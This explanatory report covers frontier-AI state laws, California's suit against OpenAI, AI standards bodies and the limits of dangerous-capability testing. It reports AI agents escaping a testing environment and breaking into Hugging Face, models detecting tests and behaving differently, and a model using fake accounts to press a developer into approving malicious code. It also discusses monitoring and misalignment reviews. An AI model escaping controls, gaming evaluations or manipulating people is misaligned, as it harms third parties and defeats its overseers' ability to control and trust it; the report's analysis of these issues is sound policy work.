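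One option in between is for a state to copy SB 1047's rule that a company must write its promises objectively enough for an outsider to check. Developers could still choose weak measures, but they couldn't hide them in vague language. ARI would go further in a federal law. It wants agencies to be able to start a formal process for setting standards, base those standards partly on what leading companies have already promised, and hold every company to them. Such a law would become more demanding as standards appeared, but developers wouldn't know in advance what it would require.

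### *California v. OpenAI*

States can also sue developers under laws that were not written for AI and mention no technical standards. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under such laws in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case concerns an attack in July, when hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

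*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require physical injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Late in the bill's progress, legislators narrowed some of these categories to cover only incidents that caused actual harm.

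The vetoed SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This definition fits the July attack better, though the state would still have had to prove the increase in risk. Wiener now says Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower bill.

OpenAI agreed that SB 53 had a gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. An official could apply this definition of the conduct without a standard for measuring how dangerous a model is. But the definition is narrow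 and would leave out an agent that damaged another company's systems without exposing confidential data.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older statutes. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

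The complaint calls OpenAI's testing environment "flawed and exploitable" and its monitoring inadequate. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes from its experimental models the safeguards it puts on its public ones. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

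The introduction to the complaint argues that the safeguards were inadequate without relying on a technical standard. It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. It also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a weak environment anyway.

A court can handle the first measure much as it would a broken framework under SB 53. If OpenAI said that it monitored every test closely and it did not, a court can see the difference without an agreed benchmark for monitoring. The argument from foreseeability is harder to apply, because a court that accepts it still has to decide how much isolation and monitoring would have been enough. A technical standard could help answer this kind of question.

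OpenAI first responded publicly that the state had singled it out for a problem the whole industry shares. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions. He also said the company would work with the Attorney General on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry".

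The claim that other labs have the same problem may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But courts can find an entire industry careless, and the claim is no defence against an accusation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. The improvements since July, which according to Xinhua include more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access, suggest that better precautions were available. However, California courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of earlier fault, so Bonta would need other evidence of what OpenAI should have done.

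The fines may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted every person OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders requiring it to change how it tests its models. If he wins those orders, a judge may have to specify what safe testing requires before any standards body has done so.

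## Which standards exist, and who is writing the missing ones?

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and say that firms are unsure which rules and standards to comply with. Most of the documents that matter for frontier models cover how a company should organise its work, and a few newer ones cover how to test a model. None of the main standards bodies has published a test threshold at which a developer must withhold a model.

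### Four kinds of standard

In the earlier example, a developer's new model gives amateurs some help with growing a dangerous virus. Four kinds of standard could apply to what the developer does next.

A management-system standard covers the whole company. It requires the company to put someone in charge of managing risks, train staff, keep records, review its own performance and correct mistakes. An auditor can check all of this without expertise in virology.

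A process standard sets out the steps of a particular job. A standard for assessing risk, for example, would require a developer to list the ways someone could misuse its model, test for them, choose safeguards and write down its reasons.

A measurement standard specifies how to run the test. It might set the laboratory tasks, the number of volunteers who work with and without the model, and the scoring, so that two laboratories testing the same model would get about the same result.

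A performance standard sets the result that counts as a pass. For example, it might bar the release of any model that raises amateurs' success rate by more than ten percentage points (an invented figure). Applying that limit requires an agreed way to measure the success rate, so a performance standard depends on a measurement standard.

Many published standards mix these kinds. But a certificate for good management doesn't show that a model is safe, and a company can follow every step of a risk process and still make a bad decision.

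### What NIST and CAISI have written

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither document has a pass mark, so a company's claim to follow them is hard to disprove.

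AI 800-1, on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, is closer to what Lofgren found missing in 2024. Wiener cited it in his reply to her. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists it as a second public draft, with comments due by 15 March 2025, and lists no final version. NIST had worked on AI safety guidance under an executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

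CAISI has since turned to measurement, releasing a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose and run automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score, and how to report the results. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

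A companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, followed in February, as NIST's *New Report* announced. The statistics matter because a benchmark is a sample of the questions a tester could have asked. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. A developer whose framework sets a danger threshold at 65% could not tell from that score whether its model was above or below the threshold.

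The newest draft may matter most for the state laws. NIST asked for comments on it on 24 November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, and uplift is the difference a model makes to what people can do. Measuring uplift is the most direct way to find out whether a model gives the kind of weapons help those laws cover. An agreed method would fill a gap, but this one is still a draft.

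CAISI's name has also changed, in line with the administration's new vocabulary, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under that name, it joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in October 2026 to publish ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents, including to the government. It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls.

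The July attack on Hugging Face seems to fit the federal agencies' definition, though California said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The federal definition is therefore broader than the state legislature's, but no developer has to use it.

Some of NIST's other projects have less to do with catastrophic risk. In July 2026 it launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data they have not seen before, which makes it harder for them to score well by memorising answers. Defense One (2026) reported that the programme will begin with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST also runs an initiative on AI agents that supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on security and identity.

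The White House finalised its own framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until the framework is public, states can't cite it in laws and auditors can't check companies against it. More standards may come in January. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, six large companies have agreed with the White House on dates that month for control standards and board reviews.

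### International and industry documents

ISO writes its AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023. Companies can hire an outside firm to certify that they meet it. ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, gives guidance on managing AI risks but has no requirements that a company could be certified as meeting. The two bodies are also developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems whose parts are at different stages.

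The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said that the standard and the law differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk". In ISO's management standards, risk is about uncertainty in meeting an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A frontier developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, but the certificate doesn't cover whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

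Europe's own standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write standards on AI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These standards are all for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and not for general-purpose models like the ones the state laws cover.

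The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers those models. Its safety and security chapter is the most detailed official document on catastrophic risk. Developers who sign it agree to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also agree to report serious incidents, and CSIS notes that the deadlines depend on severity. But developers define their own tiers of danger and justify the risks they accept, so the code is mostly a process standard.

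Government testing institutes in several countries share methods through a network called NAAIMES. Its guide to evaluations, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or how to test a model's safeguards by trying to break them. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them. These omissions are sensible for a first guide, but the missing topics are the ones a developer would most need when its experts disagree about a result. Daws (2026), *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute published technical guidance in October on gaps in training and evaluating frontier models.

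The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Since 2025 it has published technical reports on capability assessments, danger thresholds and safeguards. The reports are useful accounts of what leading companies do, written by people who have run the tests. Their weakness is that the companies are describing good practice for themselves.

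| Body | Document | Kind | Status | Covers catastrophic risk? | Can an outsider check conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | AI Risk Management Framework | Process | Final, January 2023 | In general terms | Hardly |
| NIST | Generative AI profile | Process | Final, July 2024 | Yes, among other risks | Hardly |
| NIST | AI 800-1, misuse risk | Process | Second draft, January 2025 | Yes | Partly, from a developer's records |
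| CAISI | AI 800-2, benchmark evaluations | Measurement | Draft, January 2026 | Not specifically | Partly, from test reports |
| NIST | AI 800-3, statistics for evaluations | Measurement | Final, February 2026 | Not specifically | Partly, from test reports |
| CAISI | Evaluating uplift | Measurement | Draft, November 2026 | Relevant to weapons risks | Not yet |
| CAISI, NSA and CISA | Incident practices | Process | Final, October 2026 | Yes, loss of control | Partly |
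| ISO/IEC | 42001 | Management system | Final, December 2023 | Not specifically | Yes, through certification |
| ISO/IEC | 23894 | Process | Final, February 2023 | Not specifically | No, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC | 42119 series on testing | Process and measurement | Parts at different stages | Not specifically | Depends on the part |
| CEN-CENELEC | EN 18286 | Management system | Final, July 2026 | No, high-risk systems | Yes |
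| CEN-CENELEC | Other AI Act standards | Mostly process and measurement | Due by the end of 2026 | No, high-risk systems | Intended |
| European Commission | Code of Practice, safety chapter | Process | Final, July 2025 | Yes | Partly, by the EU's AI Office |
| NAAIMES | Guide to evaluations | Measurement | Final, July 2026 | Not specifically | Hardly |
| Frontier Model Forum | Technical reports | Process and measurement | Series, since 2025 | Yes | No |

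Compliance is easiest to check for the standards that deal least with catastrophic risk. A certifier can check a company against ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard covers roles, records and reviews, which look much the same in a bank and an AI laboratory. The documents on catastrophic risk leave more to the developer's judgement, so an outsider has less to check.

### How a consensus standard is made

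A consensus standard goes through a fixed series of drafts and votes. The table follows EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for the AI Act. ISO's procedure is similar but does not include a check by the European Commission.

| Stage | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request or proposal | Someone asks for a standard, and the standards bodies decide whether to take it on | Commission's first request, 2023 |
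| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text and revises it until no important objection remains | Until autumn 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies publish the draft, collect comments and vote | From October 2025 |
| Revision | The working group deals with the comments | Before the final vote |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies vote on the final text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
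| Publication | CEN and CENELEC issue the standard | July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission checks the standard against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

The dates of the enquiry and the vote come from two records of the standard's progress, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date of citation.

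Consensus here means that nobody with an important interest keeps up a serious objection and that the text wins the votes, even if some people disagree. At ISO, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve a draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. Each country has one vote, cast by its national standards body.

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 three years and two months after the Commission asked for it in May 2023.

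The people who write the standards join the committee through national standards bodies. The committee does not pay them, and their employers usually cover their salaries and travel. In JTC 21, Commission officials attend as observers who advise on the law but do not draft. Seven were registered when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman.

Four organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), they can send experts to the working groups and comment on drafts, but they are only observers in the committee itself. They still have some influence, since the small-business organisation chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286.

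Critics say big companies dominate anyway. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about this to the Ombudsman and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. The Commission replied that it had no official statistics and knew only which national body had appointed each expert. It cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21.

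The survey is some evidence against the complaint, but it counted people and not the hours they put in. A company that can pay several engineers to attend every meeting will probably influence a text more than a professor who attends when teaching allows. Outsiders can't easily check this because the committee's working documents are confidential.

Public money reduces the imbalance a little. The EU gives the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on all kinds of standards. Another EU programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts in digital standards, or less than €8,000 each on average. Standards bodies also earn money by selling their documents. DIN, Germany's national standards body, charged at least €149.80 for a copy of the draft of EN 18286, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

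### Three years and three generations of models

Frontier models change faster than this procedure can produce standards. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 4 in May 2025 and, according to CSIS, Mythos in restricted form in April 2026. Those releases were 14 and 11 months apart, with smaller updates in between. A standard that takes three years would be published about three generations after the models its drafters had in mind. OpenAI's GPT-4 was two months old when the Commission first asked for EN 18286.

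The delay has probably done little harm to EN 18286, because a company needs clear responsibilities and good records whatever its models can do. It does more damage to measurement standards, which become outdated much faster. A benchmark that no model could pass when the committee first met may be too easy by the time of the final vote, and a test built for chatbots won't show how hundreds of agents behave together.

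Committees can deal with part of this problem by standardising the test method and leaving the tasks open. They could specify how to recruit volunteers for an uplift study, choose a control group and report uncertainty, while a separate body updates the tasks every few months. AI 800-2 is closer to this model because it covers how to choose and run benchmarks in general.

### Faster documents, less agreement

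Governments and companies can write standards faster in several ways, but each involves less of the agreement that makes a consensus standard hard to dismiss.

The EU's Code of Practice took just over nine months to write. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, which began in September 2024 and ended in July 2025, two months late. They took comments from about 1,000 participants, but no national bodies voted on the text. Companies could choose whether to sign it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

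The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers unless the authorities prove otherwise. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that the codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no such presumption, though developers may rely on an approved code to show that they comply.

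Agencies can move even faster. NIST gave the public 60 days to comment on AI 800-2. CAISI also tests unreleased models under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which gives it knowledge that a standards committee would struggle to get. But NIST decides which comments to accept, and it did not plan to publish them, so readers can't tell who asked for which changes.

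Agency guidance also depends on who is in office. The body that wrote AI 800-1 has had three names since 2024, and the executive order behind its work on misuse was revoked within days of the second draft. A new administration can't abandon an ISO standard in the same way, because no government owns it.

NIST has tried to combine the two approaches with "zero drafts". Its staff collect views from interested people, write a first text and hand it to a standards body, which then puts it through the normal drafts and votes. The pilot began in 2025 with two topics, testing and the documentation of models and datasets. This could save the months a committee spends arguing before it has a first draft. It doesn't shorten the later stages, and committee members can still rewrite everything.

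### Europe postpones its rules

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, before the standards it relies on were finished. Its rules for high-risk systems require, among other things, suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Most of these rules were to apply from 2 August 2026.

Companies did not have to use the standards and could show compliance in their own way, but they would then not be presumed to comply. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which drew on interviews with 23 organisations including the AI companies Mistral and Helsing, nevertheless called harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

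The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The April deadline passed without a finished standard.

CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures that autumn. On 30 September their technical boards postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In October they agreed that a draft that passed the public enquiry vote could be published without a further formal vote. They also asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives a new target of the last quarter of 2026 for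 the whole set.

According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee objected that the shortcuts could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, since the formal vote is the last chance for national bodies to reject a text that a few people have rewritten. EN 18286 did eventually go through a formal vote.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the law as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under this proposal, the obligations would begin a set time after the Commission confirmed that support for companies, including the standards, was ready. The European Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates in a compromise reached in May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they remove the incentive for companies with experts on the committee to delay their own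 obligations by working slowly.

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The final dates are:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in listed areas such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Part of products that already need safety checks under EU law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

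In the preamble to the new regulation, EU legislators blamed the late standards for making compliance harder and more expensive than expected. They also said that member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and that the system for checking products was not ready. The rules might therefore have been delayed even if the standards had been finished on time.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first AI Act standard a few days after the delay took effect. Companies can now use the standard to show that their quality management meets the law. They still need standards for other subjects, such as accuracy and human oversight, where the technical questions are harder.

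American opponents of state laws can fairly cite Europe's delay as a case in which missing standards held up a law. The delay also shows that a missing safe harbour can cause more trouble than its legal effect suggests. European companies had the same duties with or without the standards, but legislators were concerned enough about the uncertainty to postpone those duties by a year or more.

But the Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems, not those for general-purpose models. The general-purpose rules, which are the closest match to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, began to apply in August 2025 with the Code of Practice as guidance. For frontier models, the EU chose a code that was quicker to write but had less agreement behind it, instead of waiting for JTC 21's standards.

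### Does Lofgren's 2024 statement still hold?

Developers can now find the guidance that Lofgren said did not exist. The EU's code, the federal incident practices, the Frontier Model Forum's reports and the drafts from NIST each offer sensible advice on how to organise work on catastrophic risk, though some of it isn't final and much of it is voluntary.

Her complaint about the lack of standardised tests still holds. The published work on measurement covers benchmarks, statistics and good habits in reporting. CAISI's draft on uplift comes closest to the problem, and its authors are still collecting comments. (How far developers can trust the tests they run today is a separate question, since a useful test doesn't have to be a standard one.)

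CAISI, NAAIMES, the UK institute and ISO are all working on measurement, so that gap will probably shrink. Nobody has publicly taken on setting a common limit. Each developer sets its own in its framework, as the state laws and the EU's code both direct.

One reason is that a limit isn't only a technical matter. Suppose a well-run study found that a model raised amateurs' success at a dangerous laboratory task from 2% to 6%. Experts could agree on those numbers and still disagree about whether to release the model. One could point out that the model tripled the success rate, and another that 94% of amateurs still failed. The decision also depends on how many people might try, how bad the result would be, what good the model would do and how much risk the public should have to bear.

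Legislators have defined how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but not how likely one must be before a developer has to act. The statutes refer only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. A standards committee could put a number on that phrase, but that would be a political decision made in a technical document. Legislators would have a better claim to make that decision, once they had a measurement they could trust.

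## Can today's tests show whether a frontier model is dangerous?

Today's tests can show that a frontier model is dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that one is safe. If a model helps volunteers plan a biological attack, its developer has clear evidence of danger. But a model that doesn't help them may still be dangerous, because the volunteers may have lacked time or skill, or the model may have behaved differently in response to being tested. A law that allowed a release only after a passing score would therefore rest on weak evidence, though the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require one.

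### How developers test for catastrophic risk

A developer first picks a threat, such as amateurs using its model to make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

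Developers can't ask people to build weapons to find out whether a model would help them, so they rely on substitutes. The cheapest are automated tasks, which a computer sets and scores. A developer can rerun them on every version of a model, but a good score on questions about viruses doesn't show that the model could help someone work with them. Developers also hire specialists to probe the model, which is called red teaming. Specialists can follow up on a promising answer, unlike a fixed test, but the result is their opinion.

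The most direct test is a human-uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and another group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would need to take. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for such trials at seven leading companies and found one only at Anthropic.

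In these trials, testers remove the safeguards to find out what the model can do. The developer must then judge separately whether the safeguards will hold. Safeguards include classifiers (automated filters that detect and block dangerous requests), limits on who may use the model, and security against theft of the weights. The final decision depends on both capability and safeguards, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less risky than a weaker model with none.

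### One model report: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. It tested the model for biological risks using expert red teaming, two uplift trials and automated evaluations. The table gives the main results from the tests involving people, taken from two pages of an online summary of the report, *Section 2* and *CB Threat Models*.

| Test | Result |
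|---|---|
| Probing by at least 12 experts | Median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift. The model saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. |
| Trial on writing a virology protocol | An average of 4.3 critical failures, against at least six in the comparison |
| Trial on a catastrophic biology scenario | No participant produced a plan that graders judged both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out |

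Anthropic applied classifiers and other safeguards, and judged these sufficient to keep the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". It also decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The model was good at helping with synthesis, but it tended to choose complicated plans over practical ones and couldn't reliably tell which approaches would work.

The results support the decision to apply safeguards better than the decision about CB-2. Fewer critical failures suggest that the model helped, and a developer doesn't need to know exactly how much before taking precautions. The CB-2 decision relies on what the model failed to do when these particular people used it. A median of 2 out of 4 also can't support a conclusion about new weapons until someone explains why 2 is acceptable and what score wouldn't be.

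The CB-2 decision became harder with later models. Anthropic again put Mythos 5 below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". An outside group, MCNAIR, reviewed the public evidence for that decision and found that most of it came from red teaming in which the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated test for CB-2, on designing RNA sequences, dated from a model released in May. So as its models approached the threshold, Anthropic was relying mainly on human opinion to decide whether they had crossed it.

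Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. As a result, the company raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

### What a legal pass mark would need

The breath test for drunk drivers has the properties a legislature needs before it can penalize people based on a test result. The test is valid because it measures something closely related to dangerous driving. It is repeatable because two well-maintained machines give nearly the same reading. Its error rate is known because technicians can check the machines against blood samples. Legislators can also justify the legal limit with evidence about crashes.

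Evaluations of frontier models have some of these properties, but none has all of them.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

The most worrying problem for validity is that a model may detect a test and behave differently in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that this had become more common and could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents and reviews developers' claims about risk, raised it as a possible weakness in Anthropic's alignment assessment of an earlier model, which was meant to determine whether the model tended to act against its developer's intentions. In its latest risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated this problem.

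Test results can be hard to interpret. While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about why. The scores alone don't show whether better training improved the newer models or the models recognised the test, and only the first explanation would make them safer in ordinary use.

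The bad result is much easier to interpret. Mythos 5 did something harmful, which shows that it can and sometimes will. A regulator can act on that without resolving the dispute about its successors.

A model may also have seen the answers during training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks (64) in HCAST, a METR collection of tasks for AI agents, have public solutions. It isn't clear how many of those are among the 97 that METR used in its best-known benchmark. If a model has memorized a solution, its score exaggerates what it can do on a new problem. That would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which could hurt its developer under a law with a pass mark.

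Benchmarks also become too easy. By August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models could automate AI research had saturated: models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer tell them apart. Anthropic kept its rating of this risk at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the same commentary on its August report. A saturated test shows that a model has at least a certain ability, but not how much more it can do, which a developer needs to know when a threshold is higher than the test can measure.

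### Repeatability and error

A model's score depends on how much effort testers put into raising it, for example by giving the model better instructions, more time, useful software or many attempts at the same problem. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 2025, the model was near the company's "High" threshold for biology, and extra computing could raise its scores on some tests, so OpenAI also tested a version that used more computing. Two laboratories that made different choices about computing could report different scores for the same model, even if both followed their testing instructions.

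Published scores can also look more exact than they are. METR's time horizon estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January METR (2026) published a warning from one of the measure's main authors that many people overstate its precision, though the author still believed in the core results. Time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Even a large error would not hide growth that fast, but it could easily put a particular model on the wrong side of a legal limit.

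Six of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had reported no uplift trial, so nobody could check Anthropic's result against another company's.

Small trials make errors likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of people can complete a dangerous planning task without a model and 50% can with it, which would be an alarming difference. A developer puts ten people in each group and, following a common statistical rule, reports an effect only if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. With a standard test for small groups, the trial would detect the difference only about one time in four. The other three times, the developer would report finding no significant uplift. To detect the difference four times out of five, the developer would need between 35 and 40 people in each group.

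Anthropic's graders scored many steps of each plan, which gives more information than success or failure alone, so its trials may be more sensitive than the one in this example. But the calculation shows why "we found no significant uplift" is a weak basis for releasing a model unless the developer also says how large an effect the trial could have missed.

The calculation covers only sampling error, which comes from chance differences in who took part. It leaves out the chance that the task was a poor substitute for real weapons work. A technician can check a breath test against a blood test, but nobody can check an evaluation against a set of models known to be safe or catastrophic, because no such set exists. The full error rate is therefore unknown, and recruiting more volunteers won't reveal it.

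### Different companies, different thresholds

Each company also chooses its own thresholds, and they differ. OpenAI's April 2025 framework puts a model at its highest level for biology if the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, among other conditions. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can replace an expert. A model that makes a good virologist much more productive but can't replace one might reach OpenAI's highest level and stay below CB-2.

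OpenAI says a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. This is fairly specific, but careful testers could still disagree about how many systems count as "many". In its summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic instead compared the model's skills with those of earlier models. It put Mythos 5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, and modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. That comparison doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would have reached OpenAI's Critical level.

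Reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It released the model broadly the same day, having significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. That may have been a sensible decision, but it means that OpenAI treats "Critical" as a level that calls for stronger safeguards. Legislators who adopted it as a limit on release would be using it for a different purpose.

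Companies can move their thresholds too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new chemical and biological weapons. A company should correct a threshold that turns out to be badly designed, but if a law set a pass mark, someone other than the company would have to approve the correction.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

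The August report covers February to July 2026. One section deals with misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to be able to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment in all settings is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. Its evidence for this includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, and its alignment assessment. Anthropic also considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Finally, it argues that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

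Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

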